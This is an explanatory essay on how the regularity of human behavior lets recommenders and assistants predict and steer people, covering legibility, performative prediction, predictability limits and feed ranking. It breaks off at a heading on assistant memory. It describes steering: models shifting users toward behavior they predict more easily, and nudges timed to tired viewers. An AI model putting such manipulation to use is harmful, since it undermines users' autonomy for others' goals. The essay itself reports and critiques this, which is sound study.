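# How the regularity of human behavior makes people legible and steerable to AI systems

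## What do "predictable", "legible" and "steerable" mean when said of a person?

Human behavior is repetitive. People travel the same routes, open the same apps and buy the same brands, and phones, websites and payment systems now record much of this as it happens. Companies use the records to train software that estimates what a person will probably do next, and they use the estimates to help decide what that person sees. Computer scientists, economists, lawyers and philosophers have asked how much influence this gives companies over people.

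If a woman opens the same video app in bed at about eleven each night and watches for half an hour, the company behind the app has the times in its logs. It could send her a notification at 10:50, put a series with cliffhangers at the top of her screen, or show her a subscription offer at the end of the half hour, when she is tired. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that knowing a person's habits reveals when that person is most susceptible to influence and how best to frame an appeal. This is plausible, but they support it with philosophical argument rather than measurement, and the woman may put the phone down at half past eleven whatever the company does.

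*Regularity* is repetition in behavior that makes later actions resemble earlier ones. *Predictability* is how often the best possible predictor would guess a person's next action correctly from given data. A person is *legible* when someone has recorded and ordered data about them so that an outside system can identify, describe and predict them. A person is *steerable* when others can shift their choices toward a goal that someone else has set. None of these properties guarantees the next, though it is easy to assume that it does.

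A man who eats lunch at one of five places, in no particular order, is regular because every month looks like the last. But the best guess at tomorrow's lunch is right only about one time in five. A predictor that also has his calendar may do better, which is why the definition mentions the data. A farmer who grazes the same meadow every June is highly predictable to the neighbors but may be illegible to the tax office, which has no record of the custom.

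A predictable person can be hard to steer, as studies of commuters show. *What we can learn from five naturalistic field experiments that failed* (2020) reports attempts to reduce solo driving among 68,915 employees of one large organization. The researchers tried letters and emails encouraging carpooling, non-cash incentives, and personalized travel plans. None had a positive effect. The differences between treated and untreated employees ranged from −0.01 to 0.05 standard deviations, and in four of the five experiments the effect was statistically equivalent to zero, which is a stronger finding than failing to detect an effect. Commuters can still respond to other inputs, since how steerable people are depends on the input, much as how predictable they are depends on the data. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organization that applies behavioral science to policy, calls commuting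 "a very habitual behaviour", but points to a trial in Copenhagen where a free month of public transport raised people's reported use of it, both during the trial and five months later.

Strangers, meanwhile, can be quite steerable. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 desktop internet users, 96 percent of whom did most of their searching on Google. They offered everyone in one group $10, regardless of habits, to make Microsoft's Bing the default search engine for two days, and 81 percent accepted. After that, participants received no further instructions or money. Among Google users who had accepted, 66 percent were using Bing a week after the switch and 46 percent two months after it. In a separate group, whom the researchers simply asked to choose a default, only 1.2 percent of Google users picked Bing. Of those who stayed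 with Bing, 38 percent said they preferred it and 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to, so inertia explains only part of the result.

### Legibility, from states to software

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott asked how states came to know the people they ruled. Premodern officials knew very little about their subjects' wealth, landholdings, whereabouts or even identity, which made it hard to tax or conscript them. States responded with permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, land surveys and population registers. These turned local customs into records that distant officials could read and compare.

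Scott likens the results to abridged maps, which leave out whatever does not interest officials. It is only a slight exaggeration to say that early modern treasuries reduced a forest to one number, the yearly revenue from its timber. That number left out the leaves that villagers fed to cattle, the bark they used for medicine and the sap they made into resin. But when a state enforces such a map, it can also change what the map describes. A state that registers taxable landholders gives the register's categories the force of law, and so creates the system of ownership it seemed only to record.

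Legibility in Scott's account is a capacity with varied uses. It made conscription possible, but also public-health measures and relief for the poor. Scott argues that catastrophes such as Soviet collectivization also required an ideology of total planning, an authoritarian state ready to impose it, and a society too weak to resist. He does at one point write "legible—and hence manipulable", which is a reasonable inference for a state, because a state that can find people can compel them. The company with the video app has no police, so it needs the woman in bed to respond, and her entry in the log does not guarantee that she will.

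Classification is the main part of Scott's account that carries over to software. Scott notes that large-scale capitalism simplifies as much as states do, except that for capitalists the simplification has to be profitable. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, extend the point to machine learning, which, like a bureaucracy, turns messy lives into categories an organization can act on. A census uses a few broad categories that everybody knows, whereas Netflix sorts viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities", and a viewer's next choice of film can change their position among them. People seldom learn which group they are in, so they can't dispute it as easily as they might dispute an entry in a tax register. Organizations also don't need to send out surveyors, because phones, cars and doorbell cameras produce the data in ordinary use.

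Scott's officials often had to make people's lives more regular, by settling nomads or redrawing villages, before they could read them. In *The Ascendance Of Algorithmic Tyranny*, an essay on digital platforms, Törnberg and Uitermark argue that platforms instead detect patterns in what people already do and steer people with nudges rather than commands. The platforms' records are still incomplete. A log that shows an app opening at eleven and closing at half past omits whether the viewer is bored, lonely or up with a newborn, and any of these could change how she responds to a message.

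### Forecasting an action and changing it

A forecast estimates what a person will do. Influence requires an estimate of what the person would do under a different input. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, illustrate the gap with two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella needs only the chance of rain. Someone who faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. If X is the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff, the value of a small change in X has two parts:

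dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X)

Computing the first term requires a forecast of Y, because the benefit of an umbrella depends on the weather. The last factor, ∂Y/∂X, is the causal effect of the decision on the outcome, which is zero for umbrellas. With a rain dance, the first term is zero and any benefit depends on whether dancing causes rain. A video company that reserves server capacity for eleven o'clock needs only a forecast of whether the viewer will be watching, as with the umbrella. If it hopes to keep her watching until midnight, it needs to know how its actions would affect her, as with the rain dance, and it could not learn that from a perfect record of her bedtimes alone.

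A field experiment with over 53,000 college students in New York shows what confusing the two can cost. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analyzed emails and text messages that reminded randomly chosen students to renew their applications for federal financial aid. The reminders raised the share who filed by the priority deadline from 37 to 43 percent in 2017 and from 38 to 50 percent in 2018. Suppose the college could remind only some students. A common practice is to forecast who is least likely to file and to concentrate on them. Athey and colleagues found that this did very poorly. The better criterion is the effect of the reminder on students with given characteristics x:

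τ(x) = P(files | reminder, x) − P(files | no reminder, x)

Researchers cannot observe the same student both with and without the reminders, so they assign reminders at random and compare similar students. The reminders had the largest effect on students with a moderate chance of filing anyway, who needed only a little encouragement. Among the 2017 students, reminding only the half picked by the researchers' preferred method would have achieved about 75 percent of the benefit of reminding everyone.

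The forecast still had some use here. In one of the models that did well, a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by the same factor. For example, doubling the odds raises one student's chance of filing from 50 to 67 percent, but another's from 5 to only 9.5 percent. Once an experiment has measured the factor, the college can use a forecast of who would file anyway to identify the students a reminder would affect most. Without the experiment, the college would have had to guess, and the guess that seems most natural was wrong.

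The two kinds of knowledge also mix once a forecast is in use, because people react to what the system does with it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes the general point that automated prediction systems amount to policy interventions when institutions deploy them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a service that predicts a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch. They write the error of a new model θ, after its release, as

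Risk(θ, D(φ)) + (Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)))

where φ is the model already in use and D stands for the behavior that people show under a given model. The first term falls when the new model fits present behavior better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning. The part in parentheses falls when the model shifts people toward behavior that it predicts more easily, and this they call steering. A firm with enough reach can therefore cut its errors by moving a population, in the words of *Performative Power* (2022), "towards more predictable behavior". The equation is true by construction. It establishes that the route exists, and only experiments can establish how far any firm has gone down it.

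### Individual and population regularity

An *individual regularity* is a pattern particular to one person, which a system learns from that person's data. Examples are the eleven o'clock viewing and a shopper's habit of reordering the same coffee every fifth Saturday. A company cannot exploit either pattern without access to the relevant logs or receipts.

A *population regularity* is a pattern that most people share, so a system can use it on someone it has no data about. Examples include staying with a default and clicking on whatever is at the top of a list. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured the second habit with a browser extension that more than 80 people used for five months, making about 57,000 searches. For each search, the extension randomly either left the results alone or rearranged them. Moving Google's first result down one place cut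 its clicks by 42 percent on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension combined the demotion with advertisements or shopping boxes, the loss reached 66 percent. Clicks therefore depended on how the results were arranged, and not only on people's stable preferences.

The group was small, but the design was clean. The rearrangement used no information about who was searching, so a person who hides their history from a search engine can still be influenced by the order of its results. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues treat the measured effect as a lower bound on what they call performative power, the largest average change in people's outcomes that a platform could cause by choosing a different available action.

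### The systems and their four levers

A *recommender system* is software that selects and ranks items for a user by predicted response. A video service's recommender narrows the catalog to a set of candidates, gives each a score, such as the estimated chance that this user will watch to the end, and displays the highest scorers. The service logs the user's reaction, and engineers use it to retrain the software. The scores usually depend in part on a *user model*, a stored or computed representation of one person used to predict that person's responses. *Personalization* is any change to content, timing or price based on such a model.

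An *assistant*, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a conversational AI system that answers, advises and acts for a user, often with a memory of past conversations. It composes its own replies, so it has much more room to vary what it tells each person than a recommender, which mostly chooses among things other people have made. The user may also have told it things that no viewing log contains.

Developers can train both with *reinforcement learning*, a method in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts toward actions that have produced higher rewards. For the video app, an action might be sending a notification at 10:50 or at 11:10, and the reward might be minutes watched. If late notifications lead to more minutes watched, the software will send more of them, even if nobody has written a rule about tired people. This matters for the difference between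 forecasting and influence, because a system that varies what it sends users and records the outcomes collects evidence about effects, which a log of past behavior under one unchanging input does not contain. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the release of any predictive model in similar terms, with the choice of model as the action and the model's error as the reward signal. The basic version of that theory assumes that people react to each model as if it were the first, but real users remember past notifications and may mute new ones after ignoring many.

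Whatever the training method, the system can adjust selection, timing, price and wording. Selection covers which items a person sees and in what order, as in the search experiment. Price includes discounts and payments. When Allcott and colleagues offered Google users money to use Bing for two weeks, $1 brought Bing's share of the group to 31 percent, $10 to 64 percent and $25 to 74 percent. Many people switched for a small sum, but about a quarter did not switch even for $25.

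The financial-aid reminders combined timing with wording, and the experiment tested them as a package, so it cannot separate the two effects. In the sample schedule reproduced by Athey and colleagues, the texts went out at 6 p.m. on dates from March to the end of May, before a June 30 deadline. One told students that their status was "NOT RENEWED", and another warned that they would probably pay more for college next year, an appeal to the common dislike of losses. The texts contained little personal information beyond the student's name and campus details. Wording may often work without much personalization for assistants too. According to *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), chatbots in a large British study were more persuasive when they included more facts in their answers, while tailoring the answers to the person added little.

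## How predictable are people?

The most quoted figure for how predictable people are is 93 percent, from a 2010 analysis by Chaoming Song and three colleagues. They used three months of a phone company's billing records, covering 50,000 people who used their phones often. The records showed which tower was nearest each time a person used their phone, and a tower served about three square kilometers on average. Song and colleagues estimated how often the best possible algorithm could predict a person's tower for the next hour from the towers they had been near so far. The estimate was close to 93 percent for most people and at least 80 percent for everyone. People who regularly covered hundreds of kilometers were about as predictable as people who stayed within ten.

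The study's 93 percent is an upper limit that the researchers calculated from the regularity in the records; they made no actual predictions. A typical user left no trace in about 70 percent of the hours, so the team dropped the 5,000 people with the sparsest records and extrapolated for the rest. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) points out that even call records without gaps only roughly approximate how people move.

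### From entropy to a ceiling

The calculation starts from *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit. If a man picks his lunch at random from five places, each choice has log2 5, or about 2.3 bits. The entropy is lower if he has a favorite, and lower still if his earlier choices help predict the next one. If he strictly alternates between two cafés, the entropy is zero once an observer has noticed the pattern. In general, S bits of uncertainty are equivalent to a choice among 2^S equally likely options. If Song's typical user had moved at random among the towers in their record, their location each hour would have had about 6 bits of entropy, equivalent to 64 places. The estimate that accounts for order and timing was 0.8 bits, or 1.74 places.

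A result known as Fano's inequality turns entropy into a limit on accuracy. If a person with entropy S moves among N places, no predictor can be right more often than P, where

S = H(P) + (1 − P) log2(N − 1)

and H(P) = −P log2 P − (1 − P) log2(1 − P). The term H(P) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The other term covers the cases in which it is wrong, which happen with probability 1 − P and leave N − 1 places where the person might be. Take S = 0.8 and N = 50, and try P = 0.925. Then H(P) is 0.384, and the other term is 0.075 × 5.61 = 0.421. They add up to 0.805, so the ceiling is just above 92.5 percent.

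This ceiling can be higher than the best accuracy actually possible. It assumes that when the person is not at the likeliest place, they are equally likely to be at any of the other 49, which allows the most correct guesses for a given entropy. Xu, Ding and Li (2026), in *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems*, work out the opposite case, in which an entropy of S bits is spread evenly over 2^S options and the best guess is right only 1/2^S of the time. For 0.8 bits that is 57 percent, so the best possible accuracy at that entropy can be anywhere from 57 to 93 percent. In simulations where they held the true best accuracy fixed, Xu and colleagues also found that the Fano ceiling drifted upward as they added more options. This drift matters little for 50 phone towers but a lot for thousands of words or products.

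Nobody can check an estimated limit on predictability directly against real data, because the true limit is not observable. *BER-PEF* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same group, stresses that the limit also depends on the exact task and on how the data represent people's movements, so two studies of the same people can report very different limits without either being wrong.

### The next hour and the next place

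The choice of task explains much of the 93 percent. People mostly stay where they are from one hour to the next, so a predictor can do well by guessing that nothing will change. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (Ikanovic and Mollgaard, 2016) tested this guess on phone location data from 604 participants in the Copenhagen Networks Study, most of them students at the Technical University of Denmark. With one-hour slots and areas about as large as in the 2010 study, the guess was right 88.3 percent of the time, compared with a calculated ceiling of 95.5 percent.

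They then counted each stay, however long, as a single entry and tried to predict the next different place. The ceiling fell to 71.1 percent. A simple *Markov model*, which guesses the place that has most often followed the current one, was right 39.8 percent of the time.

Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016), in *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, obtained similar figures for 454 students from the same project. The ceiling for predicting the next place was 68 percent, and their best model was right less than 45 percent of the time, although it also used the hour, the day, calls, texts and nearby Bluetooth devices. They attribute much of the difficulty to new places. Between 20 and 25 percent of moves were to places the student had not visited before in the data, which a model that chooses among past places can't predict. The students kept finding about four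 new places a week throughout the year, and about 70 percent of the places a student visited appeared only once. Cuttone and colleagues also tried to predict whether the next stop would be a new place, but their model's predictions of a new place were right only about 30 percent of the time. Students move between lecture rooms and have no fixed workplace, so a sample of office workers might well look more regular.

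One study did reach its ceiling. In *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, Lu, Wetter and colleagues (2013) calculated a ceiling of 88 percent from the call records of 500,000 people in Ivory Coast. Their Markov models were right 87 percent of the time for people whose movement patterns were stable over the period, and 95 percent for the rest. But the task was much easier. According to Cuttone and colleagues, the models had to predict only the last location of the day, and only down to the prefecture, an area comparable to a county. Most people presumably end most days in the prefecture where they live.

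An accuracy of 95 percent under a ceiling of 88 also suggests that the ceiling is wrong. Lu and colleagues attribute the excess to the changing patterns, since the standard calculation assumes that a person's habits stay the same. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) identifies another source of error. Researchers usually estimate entropy from how far a compression algorithm can shrink the record, and with short records this tends to overstate the entropy and so set the ceiling too low. *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility*, a later critique, reports that neural networks that capture long-range patterns also exceed the published limits. The estimated ceiling can therefore be too high, because Fano's inequality gives a loose upper bound, or too low, because the records are short.

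Large language models have not made it easy to predict where someone will go next. In *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026) gave one of OpenAI's GPT-5 models the movements of 1,000 Shenzhen residents up to 2 p.m. on a Monday and asked it to rank 100 candidate places by how likely each person was to go there next. With only that day's movements, the model's first choice was right 5.6 percent of the time. Six more days of history raised this to 18.5 percent. Adding age, gender, occupation and income made no detectable difference. A simple rule that ranks places by how often and how recently the person has visited them was right 33 percent of the time.

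The model again did poorly on new places. For 44.7 percent of the residents, the next place was one they had not visited earlier in the data, and the model picked it correctly only 0.4 percent of the time, worse than random guessing. The data cover a single week, so a monthly visit to a grandmother would count as new. The scores also depended on the wrong answers in the list. In the main test, the 99 wrong answers were places close to where the person already was. When Wang and colleagues instead used popular places from across the city, the model's accuracy on a subset of 300 residents rose from 22 to 64 percent, and it beat the simple rule. Any single accuracy figure for "where people go next" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which wrong answers were in the list.

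### Browsing, apps and shopping

Web browsing is also easier to predict from minute to minute than from one site to the next. *Web Routineness and Limits of Predictability* (Kulshrestha, Oliveira and colleagues, 2020) studied one month of desktop browsing by 1,455 German internet users who had produced enough data. The upper limit on accuracy in predicting which site a person would be on in the next minute of browsing averaged 85 percent. For the next different site, it averaged between 59 and 69 percent, depending on whether very short visits counted. The phone study found no differences by age or gender, but here people aged 35 to 44 were less predictable than most other age groups. Predictability was higher among people who spent more time browsing, but not among those who made more visits.

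People's daily rhythm of phone use is steadier than their choice of apps. *Apps, Places and People* (2019) summarizes earlier research in which phone use followed regular daily patterns but came in irregular bursts, and in which most apps struggled to stay relevant for more than two weeks. Someone who watches videos at eleven every evening may keep doing so after switching to a different app.

Shopping is harder to predict than movement. *The predictability of consumer visitation patterns* (Krumme, Llorente and colleagues, 2013) analyzed tens of thousands of card accounts from a North American and a European financial institution over 6 to 11 months, limited to people who made 50 to 120 purchases a month. A shopper's favorite store accounted for only 13 percent of visits in the North American data and 22 percent in the European. The best model, trained on all shoppers' transitions between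 stores, predicted the next store correctly 25 to 27 percent of the time, slightly better than models trained only on the individual shopper's transitions. Krumme and colleagues suggest that the data on other customers helps because it points to stores the shopper has not tried yet but plausibly will.

Predicting the exact product is harder still. Xu and colleagues trained 18 recommender algorithms on public datasets and recorded the best result on each. The first guess at the next item was right 0.9 percent of the time for groceries, 9.3 percent for music, and 6.8 percent for a dataset of a million film ratings. With twenty guesses, the algorithms included the right item 13, 25 and 39 percent of the time, respectively. The first guess was right far more often, 41 and 45 percent of the time, in two datasets of students working through exercises, probably because the course sets much of the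 order. People who preferred popular items were easier to predict than people with unusual tastes.

A store can tolerate a low score on the first guess because its page has room for twenty items. It may also care more about whether a customer will buy any coffee this week than about which bag they will choose. The datasets are fairly small by industry standards, and a company that also knows what a customer has searched for and looked at would probably make better predictions.

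### Predicting someone from friends' posts

A person who leaves no data of their own may still be predictable from the data of people they know. *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2017) estimates how accurately an ideal predictor could guess the next word a Twitter user would write, based on the public posts of 927 users and of the 15 accounts each of them mentioned most. The upper limit was about 53 percent using the user's own past posts, and just as high using only the posts of eight or nine contacts. Extrapolating to many more contacts raised the limit to about 61 percent from contacts alone and 64 percent from contacts and user together, so contacts alone provide 95 percent of the achievable accuracy. Bagrow and colleagues conclude that a platform could in principle profile someone who had deleted their account or never opened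 one.

The 95 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds. The researchers replaced the contacts with randomly chosen users, and in another version with random posts written at about the same times. In both versions the ceiling on predictive accuracy was 51 percent, which is 80 percent of the ceiling for the contacts and user together. Most of the predictive information therefore comes from regularities across the population, namely the English language and whatever everybody was discussing that day. The real contacts add about ten percentage points, which supports the worry about privacy, but the effect is much smaller than it first appears.

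These figures are also ceilings calculated with Fano's inequality, a method that is least reliable when there are many options. The typical user in the study had an entropy of about 6.6 bits per word and a vocabulary of about 5,000 words, which gives a ceiling near 54 percent and a lower bound, 1/2^S, of 1 percent. The comparison between friends and strangers is probably sounder than either absolute figure, since the same method produced both. Guessing someone's next word is also quite different from knowing what they will buy or how they will vote.

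### Language models that imitate people

Since 2024 researchers have tried a more direct approach: having a language model answer in a person's place. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes the broadest attempt, a model called Centaur. It was meant to replace many narrow models, such as prospect theory, which describes how people make risky choices but not how they learn or plan. Its developers took an existing language model and trained it further on more than ten million choices made by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur then predicted the choices of participants left out of the training better than established cognitive models did. Because it had not seen those participants before, its predictions relied on what people have in common and on what each participant had already done in the same experiment. The result is strong evidence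 of population regularity in laboratory tasks, but weaker evidence that anyone can forecast what a particular person will do outside them.

Other projects simulate specific individuals. Park and colleagues built agents to represent more than 1,000 people, using transcripts of two-hour interviews. They reported that the agents predicted people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when asked again. A similar project, Twin-2K-500, used the answers of more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions. Its agents, or "digital twins", were 72 percent accurate on questions held back from them, or 88 percent in relative terms, which means that people matched their own earlier answers only about 82 percent of the time.

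Such figures don't show how much the personal data contributed. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this by inviting the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share an article. The twins answered the same questions. The researchers scored accuracy as one minus the average difference between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between the humans' and twins' answers across participants, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins who did too. For comparison, they ran the same model with less information and also replaced it with random numbers.

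| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A model that knew nothing about a person was almost as accurate as one given roughly two and a half hours' worth of that person's answers. This is possible because people's answers cluster. If everyone picks 4, 5 or 6 on a seven-point scale, a model that always answers 5 has an accuracy of at least 0.83 but cannot tell any two people apart. Correlation is a better test of whether a twin resembles its own human. The personal data did raise the correlation, although 0.2 is still weak. Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but Peng and colleagues note that Park's team calculated it across each person's answers to different questions.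 Some questions draw high answers from nearly everybody, and a model can get those right without knowing whom it is imitating.

Matching the average answer is easier than matching each person's, but the twins were not especially good at either. Their mean answer differed from the human mean by about a third of a standard deviation, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Asking ten people would give an estimate about as close to the true mean. The twins' answers also varied less than human answers did and leaned toward stereotypes and excessive rationality. Peng and colleagues tested only one way of building twins, and newer models or better methods may well do better.

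Together with the Shenzhen experiment, this result suggests that the most useful data for predicting what a person will do are records of that person doing the same kind of thing. Six days of movement data more than tripled the accuracy of movement forecasts, while demographic facts did not improve them. Hundreds of answers about personality and economic preferences did little to improve forecasts of a person's answers on other subjects.

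### How far ahead

Nearly all of these figures are for predictions one step ahead. *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* warns against confusing the limit on accuracy with the *predictability horizon*, which is how far ahead a forecast can reach. A 93 percent limit on accuracy for the next hour can't be used to infer the limit for next month.

The best-known test of predicting people's lives years ahead is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. The organizers gave research teams data on 4,242 American families, with thousands of variables collected between a child's birth and age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades, eviction and a parent losing a job. Many of the 160 teams that submitted predictions used machine learning. The best predictions explained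 about 20 percent of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5 percent for the other four outcomes, which was only slightly better than a regression with four variables.

Ian Lundberg and colleagues followed up in 2024 with long interviews of 40 families from the same study. They concluded that researchers should expect such outcomes to be hard to predict even with large datasets and complex algorithms, partly because important things happen after the data end and partly because no survey asks about everything that matters. These outcomes also happen far less often than visits to phone towers and websites. A family goes home every night, which gives an algorithm hundreds of examples to learn from, but it may be evicted once or never. A one-off event has no pattern in the family's own history, so the forecaster has to rely on what happened to similar families.

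The most regular behavior is tied to the clock. Song and colleagues also looked at each hour of the week separately and found that people were at their usual place for that hour about 70 percent of the time, and about 90 percent at night. The figure dipped between noon and one and between six and seven in the evening, when people were on the move. Such routines can last for months and then change abruptly. One of the Copenhagen students regularly spent evenings at home and mornings in class until week 20, when the student's home changed.

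Over months, shoppers return to the same stores in stable proportions, but the order of their visits changes from day to day. When Krumme and colleagues artificially sorted each week's visits into a fixed order, the entropy fell sharply, which suggests that much of the uncertainty is about order, such as whether someone goes to the supermarket before or after the post office. First visits and exact choices among many similar items are hard to predict even one step ahead. If a woman watches every night at eleven, the company behind the video app could probably predict when she will next open it, as long as she has not changed jobs or lost interest, but it could seldom predict which film she will choose.

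## How do recommenders and assistants build a model of one person?

A recommender uses a record of what a person has done to predict what they will choose next. It seldom predicts the exact choice, but it only has to predict well enough to rank some items above others. An assistant may also have a record of what the person has said, including their plans, their worries and their reasons for wanting something. Both kinds of record can reveal facts that people never meant to disclose, sometimes including their identity.

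### From a log to a ranked feed

xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) describes the software behind the main feed of X, formerly Twitter, as of May 2026. The feed mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from strangers.

Services build the model from a log of events, including likes, replies and reposts, and whether someone opened an author's profile, expanded a photo or stayed on a post for a while (*dwell*, to engineers). Researchers distinguish *explicit feedback*, such as tapping "Not interested", from *implicit feedback*, such as watching a video to the end. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, point out that few people give explicit feedback, so services rely heavily on the implicit kind.

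When a user opens the feed, a neural network converts their recent history into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the user. A second network does the same for each post. The software then multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. A higher total means a closer match. With lists of two numbers, a user at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.74 with a post at (0.8, 0.2) but 0.18 with a post at (0.1, 0.9). The small demonstration model that xAI released uses lists of 256 numbers. During training, the numbers take whatever values make the predictions work; engineers do not assign them meanings such as "likes baking".

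This matching step picks candidates from posts all over X, and a separate store supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Filters remove posts that the user has already seen, that contain words they have muted, or that come from people they have blocked. A *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, then processes the user's history as a sequence and estimates the probability of 15 different responses to each remaining post. Four of them are negative: marking the post as uninteresting, and muting, blocking or reporting. The score of a post is

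score = Σ (weight × P(action))

Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts 1, a reply 5 and a block −50. A recipe with a 10 percent chance of a like, a 1 percent chance of a reply and a 0.1 percent chance of a block scores 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.10. An inflammatory post with chances of 5, 6 and 0.2 percent scores 0.05 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.25, so it ranks higher even though the user is only half as likely to like it. The ranking combines predictions about the user with weights that reflect what the company wants from the user.

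The software then lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of strangers' posts, and shows the user the top of the list. It adds the user's reactions to the log.

A system that always shows the highest-scoring items learns little about the rest. If a user has never come across a post about astronomy, their log contains no evidence of whether they would enjoy one. The usual remedy is *exploration*, sometimes showing an item because the response to it is uncertain. A service might fill one slot in twenty at random, or raise the scores of items on subjects it has little data about. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, mentions exploration as the standard solution to the *cold start*, the lack of data about a new user. xAI's description of the X feed contains no exploration step. Posts from strangers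 add variety, but the software selects them because it predicts a good response, so they provide little evidence about subjects it predicts the user will dislike.

### One user over five evenings

Suppose that Marta, an invented user, joins a service of this kind on a Monday and opens it every night at eleven. She likes baking and has no interest in motorcycles. A simple counting rule can stand in for the transformer. Say that the average user lingers on one in ten posts about either subject. The rule treats this average as if Marta had already seen ten posts and lingered on one, and then adds her own record:

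estimate = (1 + posts lingered on) / (10 + posts seen)

| Evening | What happens | Baking | Motorcycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Marta sees two posts on each subject and lingers on one about baking | 17% | 8% |
| Tuesday | She lingers on four of six baking posts | 33% | 8% |
| Wednesday | Her brother borrows the phone, lingers on six of eight motorcycle posts and skips four baking posts | 27% | 35% |
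| Thursday | Marta skips ten motorcycle posts and lingers on five of six baking posts | 39% | 23% |
| Friday | She skips six more motorcycle posts and lingers on seven of ten baking posts | 47% | 19% |

On Monday, the service has almost no data about Marta except whom she follows, roughly where she is and what other people like. By the end of Tuesday, it has identified her interest in baking. On Wednesday, it ranks motorcycles above baking because someone else uses her phone and the log doesn't record the change. On Thursday, baking moves back above motorcycles, but only after the service has shown Marta ten posts she didn't want. By Friday, baking is well ahead, but the service estimates that she lingers on 47 percent of baking posts, still far below the 71 percent she lingered on when she was holding the phone.

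A trained sequence model might recover from Wednesday faster than this rule, since its training data would include many histories with brief bursts of odd activity. The model also draws on what other users did next. If people with histories like Marta's often went on to linger on posts about newborns, such posts may rise in her feed even if she has never mentioned a baby and nobody at the company has written down "new parent".

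Users sometimes try to influence what a recommender shows them. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 people who used apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and found that they often clicked on posts to get more like them, or skipped quickly past posts to get fewer. In a log, a click made for this purpose looks the same as one made out of curiosity.

### Why habits carry so much information

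Many similar evenings are much stronger evidence about a person than one evening. Haupt models what a service observes as σ = θ + ε, where θ is the person's true taste and ε is error. For Marta, the error includes stray taps, unusual moods and her brother. If the errors on different evenings are independent, averaging over n evenings reduces the typical error to 1/√n of its size on one evening, so 25 evenings reduce it to a fifth.

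Haupt's model can show what this is worth. Imagine that 20 percent of viewers prefer documentaries and 80 percent prefer thrillers, and that a well-meaning service tries to give each viewer the right one. Give documentary lovers a true taste of 0 and thriller lovers a true taste of 1, and let one evening's observation have an error with a standard deviation of 1. The best policy is to recommend documentaries only when the observed average falls below

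x* = 1/2 + κ² ln(α / (1 − α))

where α is the minority's share, here 0.2, and κ is the standard deviation of the average. After one evening, the threshold is −0.89, and a documentary lover has only a 19 percent chance of getting documentaries. After five evenings the chance is 69 percent, and after 25 it is 99 percent. With few data, the service does best to treat almost everyone as a member of the majority, which is a population regularity. Repetition lets it rely on individual regularity instead.

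More generally, Haupt proves that when the errors are symmetric between the two groups, the service recommends the minority's favorite at a rate no higher than the minority's share of the population. People with unusual tastes therefore have the most to gain from an accurate model of themselves, at least when the service is trying to please them.

Averaging only removes errors that vary. If the brother borrowed the phone every Wednesday, his taste would become a stable part of Marta's profile, and more data would not help, but using the time of day might. A log doesn't record a person's mood or who they are with, but both tend to vary with the time of day. If the brother uses the phone at six and Marta uses it alone at eleven, a model that includes the hour can make different predictions for each time, even though nobody has told the company about the brother. The same method could work for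 one person who wants news at breakfast and something undemanding at night.

xAI does not list the time of day among the inputs to X's feed. One documented use of the clock appears in OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page. To avoid showing ads to children, OpenAI predicts whether users are under 18 from several signals, including their "typical times of use" and the general topics they discuss. The clock is a rough substitute for facts about a person's life, and it can mislead after a change of job or the arrival of a baby.

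### What assistants remember

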